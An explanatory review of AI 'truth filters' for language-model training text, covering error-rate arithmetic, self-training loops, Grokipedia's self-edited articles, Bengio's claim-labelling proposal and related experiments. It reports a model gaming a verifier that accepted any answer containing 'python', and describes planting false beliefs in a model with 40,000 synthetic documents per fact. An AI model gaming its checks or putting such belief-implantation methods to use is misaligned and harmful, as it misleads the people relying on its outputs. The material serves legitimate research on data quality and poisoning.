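# AI truth filters for web text: how accurate they are, and when a model can safely train on what it accepts

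## What a truth filter does and how its errors are counted

A truth filter is an AI system that judges whether claims in web text are true. Its verdicts determine which text enters a language model's training set. Language models train on very large collections of web pages, which contain wrong dates, rumours, outdated medical advice and invented quotations that a model can repeat. Developers already filter web text automatically, mostly to remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages. Filtering for truth is harder, partly because the only systems that can judge that much text are themselves language models, which learned from the same web.

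A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a model can safely train on what a truth filter accepts. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it counts accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as the same kind of error, though their consequences are very different. If one claim in ten is false, a filter that accepts everything is 90% accurate and removes nothing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports the two error rates separately because one agreement statistic can hide which way a system errs. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the mistakes fall in the same places each time, which matters a great deal once a filter's output shapes the next filter.

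### From a web page to a decision

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides automated fact-checking into extracting claims, retrieving evidence and reaching a verdict. A training filter needs a fourth step, deciding whether to keep the text.

A truth filter first extracts individual claims, because a page is rarely true or false as a whole. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses software to split news, broadcasts and social media into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday, and treats the checkable part of a sentence as a claim. A classifier then discards material such as predictions, which nobody can verify yet, reducing hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. Human journalists check what remains, which isn't feasible for a filter that must process billions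 of pages. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting a claim into parts helps only when each part gets its own matching evidence, and can otherwise make the verdict worse.

The evidence step varies a lot between systems. In the pipeline of Lin and colleagues, the model sends the claim to Google Search, takes the title and snippet of the top result and summarises whatever is relevant to the claim. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a more thorough search that finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages, cuts them into chunks and keeps the five closest to the claim. The verdict can be no better than the evidence the search finds. On two scientific benchmarks, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that search returned long documents more often simply because they contain more words that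 resemble the claim.

In the last step, a language model reads the claim alongside the evidence and gives a verdict. The classifier in *Stick to What You Know* answers "supported" or "not supported", and its answers help build training data for another model. It checked a model's own output rather than web text, but it is otherwise a working truth filter. Published accuracy figures often cover only this last step. Lin and colleagues tested 16 models on all the stages and found significant gaps between a model's accuracy on ready-made claims and its competence over the whole process.

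The filter then has to remove text, and how much true text it keeps depends on whether it removes whole pages or single sentences. If a filter wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, independently of one another, and drops any page with a rejected claim, a page of 20 true claims survives with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Deleting single sentences keeps more text but leaves gaps in the argument. The figures below count claims, so they assume that the filter can remove one claim without affecting the claims around it.

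### The self-training loop

In a self-training loop, a model filters a crawl of the web, and developers train a new model on the text it accepts. The new model then filters the training text for its successor, and so on. If a filter accepts a false claim, the next model trains on it just as it trains on true ones, and then has to judge whether similar claims are true.

On June 20, 2025, Elon Musk announced a similar plan, in which his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the corrected version (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). This plan requires more of the model than filtering does, because a model that rewrites text can add errors as well as miss them.

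Most research on such loops concerns a model's own answers to math or programming problems. The system that accepts or rejects those answers is usually called a verifier, and it plays the same role as a filter. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reduces the loop to two quantities, the errors the verifier can detect and the errors in its blind spot, meaning the wrong answers it accepts. Each round corrects a share of the detectable errors, and some of that improvement carries over to the errors in the blind spot. But the wrongly accepted answers also go back into training as if they were correct. The calculation assumes that the blind spot stays the same from round to round, which the paper identifies as its least realistic assumption.

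### Quality, reputation and agreement

Several existing tools look like truth filters but measure something else, and the most widespread of these are quality filters. The text in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web dataset, was selected by a classifier that imitates a language model's scores for educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the scoring prompt, which gives points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but none for being true. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the facts. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. One customer's notes on chocolate tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, just short of the usual cut-off of 3. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, about 6% of the documents went from a score of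 2 or less to passing the cut-off.

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) scores factual accuracy separately from structure and engagement, because a page can be engaging and wrong. But its judge, a language model, compares two excerpts and picks the one it considers more accurate without looking anything up. The small scorers trained on those choices have a mean accuracy of 0.917 across six criteria, where accuracy means agreement with the judge.

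Checking a source's reputation takes even less work. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) labels posts on X by checking the sites they link to against lists of credible and non-credible publishers. It states that the labels measure the publisher and not the claim, and they cover only about 2.2% of the posts. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) train a web-page scorer on labels that begin as a weighted average of three rating services' scores for the source, so two unaltered articles from the same outlet start with the same score whatever they claim. Reputations can also become outdated, because a site may start with highly credible articles and decline later, as Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) point out in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* A good reputation makes a claim more likely to be true,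 but checking reputation won't identify a false sentence in a respectable newspaper or a true one on a bad blog.

Accuracy figures are distorted most by confusing truth with agreement with a supplied document. Valjakka and colleagues define the two criteria for answers to questions that come with a short reference answer. An answer fails on *reference faithfulness* if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on *factual correctness* only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference is "Mary Shelley". The answer "Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818" is correct but unfaithful, because the reference does not mention the date. When automatic labellers that applied strict faithfulness were compared with human labels on 900 answers, they mostly erred by marking good answers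 as bad. A web filter can also make the opposite error and accept a false claim because it matches a retrieved document that is wrong.

### Claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false

Much of the text on the web can't be sorted into true and false. "The best cup of tea I have had" is an opinion. "The prime minister is visiting Paris" may have been true on the day it was written and false by the weekend. Other statements are either true or false, but the answer isn't written anywhere a search could find it.

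Fact-checking systems add labels beyond true and false. *OpenFC* (2026) uses four. A claim is "supported" when the evidence directly confirms its core and "refuted" when the evidence directly contradicts it. It gets "not enough information" when it is too vague, or when reliable evidence is missing or too indirect, and "conflicting evidence" when credible sources disagree. The instructions also set a cut-off date for evidence, so each verdict applies as of that date. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) also separates real disagreement from conflict due to outdated information, where a newer statement has replaced an older one. Unverified and outdated claims are common. The dataset in *CoVer* (2026) includes 13,087 instances of unverified claims presented as facts and 9,508 of outdated information.

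Adding more labels can introduce new errors. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that models answered "refutes" too often when given four labels on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of claims checked against web evidence. Having only two labels causes a different problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tests models on sentences about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", for which a model's training gives no real support either way. A two-way classifier must label such a sentence true or false, and may do so with high confidence. The paper uses a third category for these sentences, but that category reflects what the model has learned rather than what is true, so a true sentence about an obscure village can also be placed there.

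A filter therefore needs a third verdict, "unverifiable", and a rule for handling text that receives it. Dropping all such text would remove opinion, personal recollection and much recent news, while keeping it would let in rumours.

### Counting the errors

For claims that are in fact true or false, four quantities describe what a filter does.

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of false claims in the text before filtering.
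- The false-acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of false claims that the filter accepts.
- The false-rejection rate, *r*, is the share of true claims that it rejects.
- Contamination, *c*, is the share of false claims in the accepted text.

These rates depend on what the filter does with claims it judges unverifiable. If it drops them, the true ones count towards *r*. If it keeps them, the false ones count towards *a*.

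Contamination follows from the other three. A fraction *pa* of all claims is false and accepted, and a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) is true and accepted, so

*c* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

A filter that wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones is 90% accurate on any text, but its contamination, the share of accepted claims that are false, depends on how many of the claims were false to begin with. If 10% of 10,000 claims are false, the filter accepts 100 of the 1,000 false claims and 8,100 of the 9,000 true ones, so contamination is 100/8,200, or 1.2%. If 30% are false, it accepts 300 false claims and 6,300 true ones, and contamination rises to 4.5%.

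The formula is easier to read as odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that a claim is false by *a*/(1 − *r*), which here is one ninth. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, and odds of 3 to 7 become 1 to 21. When both error rates are small, halving *a* roughly halves contamination, while halving *r* barely changes it. *r* mainly determines how much true text the filter throws away.

Holding accuracy fixed shows how little it pins down. All four of these filters are 90% accurate on the same 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them false:

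| *a* | *r* | False claims accepted | True claims lost | Contamination | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 10 | 990 | 0.1% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 900 | 1.2% | 0.80 |
| 55% | 5% | 550 | 450 | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 10.0% | 0 |

The last column is Youden's *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*, a measure borrowed from medical testing. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it for verifiers in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. A *J* of 1 means the verifier is perfect, 0 means its verdicts carry no information about truth, and a negative value means they are misleading. Similarly, the text a filter accepts is cleaner than the original exactly when *J* is above 0.

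However, *J* does not determine contamination. A filter with *a* = 1% and *r* = 19% and one with *a* = 19% and *r* = 1% both have a *J* of 0.80, but on the 10,000 claims above, 0.1% of the text accepted by the first is false, compared with 2.1% for the second.

### Random and systematic error

These rates don't show which claims the filter gets wrong. An error is random if it depends only on whether the claim is true, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the claim or its wording and so recurs wherever that feature appears. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built both kinds into a verifier for arithmetic problems. They created random errors by flipping verdicts with a fixed probability, and one of their systematic errors by making the verifier accept any answer that contained the word "python". Moderate random error slowed learning but left the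 final result much the same. The "python" rule drove performance close to zero because the model learned to produce Python-like code with arbitrary numbers as its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier error, concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

A model under training adjusts to its verifier, but web pages don't adjust to a filter unless their authors learn what gets through. Even when nobody is trying to fool the filter, it matters whether its errors are random or systematic. The filter from the worked example accepted 8,200 claims, 100 of them false. If its errors are random and independent between passes, running it again on those claims lets through only 10 of the false ones and cuts contamination to about 0.14%, but also rejects another 810 true claims. If its errors are systematic, the same 100 false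 claims pass every time the filter runs. In a self-training loop, the next filter will also have trained on those 100 claims as accepted text.

There are three positions on what to do about this. The one that trusts the model most is Musk's plan, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, for Grok to use its advanced reasoning to delete errors and fill gaps in the corpus, then retrain on the result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes labeling claims. It would store most ordinary text as a record that someone claimed something, and write only measurements, computations, proofs and hypotheses still under test in the form of plain fact. The third position is that corrections must come from outside the loop of filtering and retraining, through measurement, formal proof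 or human investigation, because a filter cannot remove errors it cannot detect.

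## The case for letting a model clean its own training text

Elon Musk's plan for Grok is the best-known proposal to have a model clean its own training text. According to The Decoder, his reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He also asked X users for "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true, so the plan was partly meant to change Grok's answers on contested subjects.

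Training on millions of pages exposes a model to most well-known facts many times in different words, so it can often detect when one page contradicts the rest. If errors vary from page to page while the truth is repeated, a model trained on flawed text can end up more accurate than the typical page in it. It could then correct that page, and its successor would start from better text.

### Grokipedia

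xAI doesn't appear to have published results from a Grok model retrained on a corrected corpus. The closest thing it has released is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. It opened on October 27, 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", as Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, recounts. This is the June plan on a smaller scale, with one encyclopedia in place of the whole corpus.

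Grok also edits the result. DiResta and Robertson collected 225,496 suggested edits and found that two automated Grok accounts had submitted 57.8% of them. Grok reviews the suggestions too, and it approved 76.5% of the factual ones. That approval rate doesn't measure how many of the edits were right, because Grok was often judging its own proposals. The reviews stopped around April 24, 2026 without announcement, and the site didn't start updating again until late September.

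Saeed and Razniewski (2026) independently checked Grokipedia's accuracy in *LLMpedia*. They had a language model write encyclopedia articles from memory, without search, and compared them with Grokipedia's on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against evidence. Grokipedia's share of supported claims was 6.9 percentage points lower than LLMpedia's when the evidence was Wikipedia, and 2.9 points lower when it came from a list of 133 other sites. The Wikipedia comparison is a little unfair to Grokipedia, since any correction of a Wikipedia error would count against it, but Grokipedia also did worse when checked against the other sites.

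Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read the Grokipedia article about himself, which is labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He found 32 errors in 5,600 words, seven of them apparently invented. The article borrows heavily from his Wikipedia article, which is 700 words long and has no errors. A second Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Adair is only one subject, but he is unusually well placed to spot the mistakes. He also thought Grok was good at finding details in obscure corners of the internet, and he noted that Wikipedia's article contains no criticism of his work.

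Grok's changes also vary with the subject. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that much of Grokipedia's text derives from Wikipedia, but that articles on elected officials and controversial topics depart from it more than others. Grokipedia also cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that 88% of 200 Grokipedia articles on core topics had a smaller share of academic sources than the matching Wikipedia articles. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 biographies of American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author wrote it. The most liberal politicians' biographies move further left. These studies don't measure truth directly, but their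 findings are what we would expect to see if Grokipedia had systematic errors.

Defenders of self-cleaning can fairly reply that Grokipedia is one company's product, and that its owner wanted it to differ from Wikipedia on politics. The general argument for self-cleaning doesn't depend on Grokipedia.

### How a student can become more accurate than its labels

The best theoretical support comes from Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a student model trained only on the labels from an imperfect classifier makes fewer mistakes than that classifier.

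The student is trained to match the labels it receives and to give the same answer to examples that are neighbours. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations, such as slightly blurring a photograph or paraphrasing a claim, can turn both into the same thing.

The proof needs two assumptions about the data. The first is *expansion*. Take any small set *V* of examples from one class, such as photographs of dogs. Its neighbourhood *N*(*V*) must be at least *k* times as large:

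*P*(*N*(*V*)) ≥ *k* · *P*(*V*),

where *P* is the share of the class and the neighbourhood can't exceed the whole class. "Small" means no larger than the share of examples that the labeller gets wrong in its worst class. The second assumption is *separation*: only a small share of examples, μ, lie so close to another class that a small alteration would change the right answer. The labeller must also be wrong on less than a third of every class, and *k* must be above 3.

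If the student copies a set of wrong labels, it must also give the wrong answer to the neighbours of those examples to stay consistent. By expansion, there are many such neighbours, and if the copied set is large enough, the correctly labelled neighbours outnumber it. The student would then disagree with more labels by copying the wrong ones than by rejecting them. So the best student rejects most of them, even though nothing in its training identifies which labels are wrong.

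This leads to the bound

student's error ≤ 2/(*k* − 1) × labeller's error + 2*k*/(*k* − 1) × μ.

If the labeller is wrong 10% of the time, *k* is 5 and μ is zero, the student is wrong at most 5% of the time. This limit rises to 7.5% if μ is 1%, and to 10% if μ is 2%, which is no better than the labeller. In general, the theorem guarantees improvement only when μ is below (*k* − 3)/(2*k*) times the labeller's error rate. The student may still improve when μ is higher.

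For a truth filter, the two classes are true and false claims. The labeller wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of the true claims and wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of the false ones, and both rates must be below one third. One of the 90%-accurate filters in the earlier table, with *a* = 55% and *r* = 5%, fails this condition. A filter with both rates at 10% meets it, but the theorem bounds only the student's total error. If 10% of claims are false, a student with a total error of 5% could accept half of all false claims, five times the labeller's rate. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the next round of text will be cleaner.

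### Why errors that cluster by topic break the argument

Expansion is plausible for photographs of dogs because a chain of small changes can lead from almost any dog to any other. False claims aren't connected this way, since no series of paraphrases leads from a false claim about a medieval king to one about a vaccine. In a blog post about the theorem, the Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that the assumptions may fail when a large class is made up of smaller, sparsely connected classes.

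A filter could be tested on 1,000 false claims, 100 on each of ten unrelated topics, and accept 100 of them. If it accepts ten per topic, each mistake is surrounded by correctly labelled claims on the same topic, and a consistent student can correct it. If it accepts all 100 claims about one vaccine, their neighbours are other false claims about that vaccine, also wrongly labelled. The neighbourhood is no larger than the set itself, so *k* is about 1 and the proof no longer applies. The filter's false-acceptance rate is 10% in both cases, so measuring that rate would not reveal the difference. Consistency can even add errors. If the filter wrongly accepts 80 of the 100 vaccine claims, a student trained to give one answer for the whole group will do best by accepting the other 20 as well.

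Separation is also doubtful for facts. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" differ by one word, and a wrong date may differ from the right one by a digit. The student would have to treat paraphrases as neighbours but not these pairs, which requires much of the knowledge it is supposed to learn.

The push towards consistency is also essential because without it, as the Stanford AI Lab explains, a student can fit the labels perfectly and reproduce the labeller's mistakes. Ordinary language-model training has no explicit step that enforces consistency. A model may pick up some from reading the same fact in many forms, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

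### Training on what the model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) also provides direct experimental evidence from language models. It tests which text makes a model hallucinate less after finetuning, a short extra round of training. The experiments used three models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families, and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

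The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model's own answers, ten per prompt. The researchers split it into single claims and filtered those in one of two ways. The external filter kept a claim if a separate checking model found support for it in the Wikipedia text. The internal filter was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the claim is true. They kept the number of claims equal across these training sets, because the length of an answer affects its accuracy. Then they asked each finetuned model about new subjects and counted the claims that Wikipedia supported. These are the percentages for Mistral:

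| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia, filtered by probe | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Own answers, filtered by probe | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

Training Mistral on its own answers, filtered by the probe, cut the share of unsupported claims in biographies from 70.4% to 23.4%. Training it on Wikipedia cut the share only to 45.1%. When models trained on their own answers, filtering with the probe beat checking against Wikipedia in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 points, even though the probe selected less accurate text. This is probably because training on correct but unfamiliar facts leads a model to state things it doesn't know, while training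 on familiar ones leads it to stay within its knowledge.

This is the best result for the self-cleaning view, but the finetuned models make far fewer claims. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to answer 29% of the time, up from 1%. Training on Wikipedia had nearly the same effect on length and refusals, so the comparison between training texts is fair, but some of the improvement over the original model comes from making fewer claims. The probe also depended on outside information, because it was trained on labels that the external filter had produced by checking claims about other subjects against Wikipedia.

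The bigger problem is that the experiment favors claims already familiar to the model, whereas pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, is meant to teach it new things. With Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. A filter like that would keep a new model from learning anything its predecessor didn't already accept as true.

### Filters that already choose training text

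Large-scale selection by a learned filter is already routine, and bigger filters seem to do it better. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model from the Russian search company Yandex, shows how much useful text such filters can discard. Yandex's researchers searched for web pages that helped answer factual test questions, and confirmed through training experiments that adding the pages raised a model's scores. They then looked for those pages in their own training data. The final corpus contained 35% of them, the filters had removed 24%, and the other 41% had never been in the raw collection. So the filters discarded 24 of every 59 useful pages they received, or about 41%.

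The researchers then had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two classifiers had similar classification scores but ranked documents quite differently. Adding the documents the larger classifier rated highly gave the most consistent gains, which showed that the smaller one was rejecting valuable text.

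Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex instead ran classifiers that need less compute first and set them to let through almost anything relevant, so the larger one processed only about 5% of the corpus. This cascade kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute.

Yandex's experiments with rewriting are also relevant to Musk's plan. The team used models to restate factual passages in other styles and turn them into questions and answers. In a small test, adding both kinds of rewrite to the repeated originals raised factual scores by 6.9 points over repetition alone. The expected gains didn't appear in longer training runs, where each useful fact made up a smaller part of the text. After the team rewrote many more pages, the rewriting added about 3 points on a harder test.

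These results suggest that a model could filter and rewrite its own training text. But the classifiers selected pages for useful facts without checking whether those facts were true, and the rewriting was meant to preserve a page's content rather than correct it.

### The objection that filters reward style

Critics argue that a learned filter scores text more on how it is written than on what it says. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that all three quality classifiers they tested gave higher scores to Wikipedia-style rewrites, and FineWeb-Edu's did so in all 26 subject areas. Part of the problem comes from the language model whose scores the classifiers are trained to imitate. Human annotators who followed the same instructions on 100 documents gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's, on a scale of 0 to 5. The researchers picked documents whose scores had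 changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that small filters pick up a preference for polished prose from the larger model, which would raise the score of a false claim written in good encyclopedic prose.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether developers need filters at all. They took a sample of 670 million tokens (word fragments) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted other text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would give better results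 than filtered text at around 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Below that level, they expect filtering to remain important.

The reply to both papers is that judging quality differs from judging truth. A system that extracts a claim and compares it with evidence should depend less on the page's style, and developers can train against the remaining bias. An original page and its Wikipedia-style version are neighbours under the expansion theorem, so a filter could learn to give both the same verdict. That would stop it favouring one style, but wouldn't show which verdict was right. Mohri and colleagues also make an exception for falsehoods. A large model can ignore gibberish, but they expect it to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. If so, filtering for truth could stay useful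 long after filtering for quality stops helping.

How useful a filter is depends on how common such falsehoods are. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio was higher still in astronomy and biology, and in world religions they found no contradicting documents. On settled subjects like these, a model's own verdicts should be fairly good, but it would probably learn the right answers without a filter. A filter has more to remove where false claims are often repeated, but a model trained on the same web is most likely to have learned those claims as facts.

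## The case for labelling claims instead of deleting them

A truth filter has to judge each claim before the new model trains. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposes postponing that judgment. His design keeps nearly all the text, labels it, and has the new model estimate how likely each claim is to be true. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in 2025, is developing the design under the name Scientist AI. LawZero's main aim is a model that predicts the world without picking up human goals, but labelling the training text is also an alternative to filtering it.

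Bengio and colleagues call the labelling step *epistemic contextualization*. In a 2025 conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called it a "truthification pipeline" because its output consists only of true statements. "Compound C cures migraine" may be false, but "a blog post of 3 May said that compound C cures migraine" is true if the post said so. Each record takes one of two forms. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, with the venue and time. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Anything that is not a factual observation becomes a communication act by default, and in the talk Bengio included even the claims in scientific papers.

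Labelling a claim as something someone said handles the opinions and rumours that a true-or-false filter can't sort, because it can be a fact that someone said "Red is the best color". The pipeline therefore needs no "unverifiable" verdict, and it doesn't throw away true text by misjudging it. It also keeps false claims, which a model has to know about to predict what people will say.

### The flat Earth, step by step

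Bengio and colleagues use an example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The pipeline records that the FAQ made this claim in 2025.

The system is then trained to explain the record. Its main component is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes possible explanations in plain sentences. Statisticians call these sentences *latent variables* because nobody has observed whether they are true. Whenever a record says that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" as one of the explanations. The predictor therefore has to assign a probability to the claim that the Earth is accelerating upward, and to rival explanations such as a group of people sharing a false belief.

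That probability also has to fit the other records. A dropped ball can't separate the two theories, because it would fall the same way on an accelerating disc. But gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, and it would feel the same everywhere on a rigid disc accelerating upward. After training, a user can ask for the probability that the Flat Earth Society makes the claim, which should be near 1, or, in the factual form, the probability that the Earth is accelerating upward, which should be near 0. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that users can only ask an ordinary language model what a person would say.

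In the same interview he argued that the model needn't believe the Earth is flat even if a lot of people say so. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the odds that the Earth is flat start at one to a million, and the model treats everyone who says so as an independent witness, twice as likely to say it if it is true. Each statement doubles the odds, so 20 statements multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million, and flat and round become equally likely. Now let the model consider a shared cause, a movement whose members say the Earth is flat whatever its shape. Call the probability that such a movement would exist on a round Earth *g*, and suppose its members talk just as people on a flat Earth would. The statements are then at most 1/*g* times as probable on a flat Earth as on a round one, so

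odds after *n* statements ≤ odds before × 1/*g*,

however large *n* is. If *g* is 10%, a million posts can raise the odds only tenfold, to one in 100,000.

The protection is much weaker for a claim that was plausible to begin with, such as an invented quotation from a politician, which no measurement contradicts. If the odds that the quotation is genuine start even and *g* is again 10%, repetition can raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. That may be a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, and reporting it is better than stating the quotation as fact, but labelling can't make up for evidence the web lacks.

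### What the accuracy argument proves

The predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*,

*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P₀*(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*),

the probability of a statement *y* in a context *x*, given a starting distribution *P₀* and the *n* training records *Dₙ*. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor accurate if it comes close to this posterior, reads statements as intended and avoids unwarranted confidence. The posterior can itself be wrong if the records are misleading or too few.

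Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask as training continues. For a small tolerance ρ, say 0.1, an answer is overconfident if the predictor gives a probability above 95% (1 − ρ/2) when the posterior is below 90% (1 − ρ), or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Every such answer differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, so the result follows directly from their assumption that training makes differences of any fixed size vanishingly rare. The result is correct, but it gives no estimate of how much computation a developer would need.

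Another result covers statements that someone could in principle deduce from the data. With unlimited data and computation, the predictor comes to classify these as an ideal reasoner would, provided that the explanations it can consider include a correct model of the world and the data keep revealing more about that model. Most claims on the web can't be deduced this way, and for those the argument covers only whether the posterior probability lies within a given range.

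Bengio and colleagues also assume, more importantly for web text, that explanations in terms of facts will come to dominate, because the world causes people's beliefs and one fact can explain many statements. This is plausible for a chemical property that many laboratories have observed. But when thousands of statements repeat a rumour, the fact that best explains them may be that people copied one another, which doesn't show whether the rumour is true.

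They also assume that the factual form keeps its meaning in fields where the model has seen no verified facts, such as much of history and psychology. If it doesn't, "X is true" could come to mean something like "the people who are usually believed say X". Both meanings give the same answers on settled subjects, so the fault would show only where those people are wrong. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

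Bengio and colleagues describe both assumptions as premises to test. So far they have only proposed the tests, which would compare a model's answers to the same claim in the two forms, across paraphrases and translations, and in fields where the training text contained almost only claims. LawZero doesn't appear to have published an experiment with such a predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its press release for the paper, presents a formal case with experiments to follow. When 80,000 Hours asked about training a rough early version, Bengio said that was "exactly the plan", and *How to keep AI in check?*, a Be Giant magazine article from November 10, 2026, describes the system as still being built. The paper sets out requirements for the labelling pipeline but no finished algorithm.

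### Documents that models believed despite a warning

The closest experimental evidence is unfavourable to labelling. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply a language model can absorb a false fact, and in some experiments they marked the false text as false.

The researchers used 24 false facts. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, or believable news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to LIV Golf in 2022. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time. They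 then asked it open-ended questions, and another model judged whether each answer matched the false version or the true one.

Models finetuned on documents without warnings usually adopted all but the most absurd false claims, applied them in related tasks and defended them in debate. They typically adopted a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. The basic version said that the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts, and another announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Warnings inside training conversations had similar effects. Yet when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy,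 the models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the text as false. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or they absorbed the content anyway.

Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that did prevent the false beliefs. They trained a model on conversations that opened with a statement that the facts were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they questioned the model without that opening, it did not hold the false beliefs in any category. The same opening at the top of documents worked fully only for the absurd facts. The researchers think that telling the model to pretend limits the effect of the training to a role the model plays.

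Bengio and his colleagues want each record to name its author and venue so that the predictor can give reliable sources more weight. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, the model's belief in them hardly changed. But the documents all agreed with one another, so the model had no chance to learn that some sources were better than others. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggesting that models can learn this.

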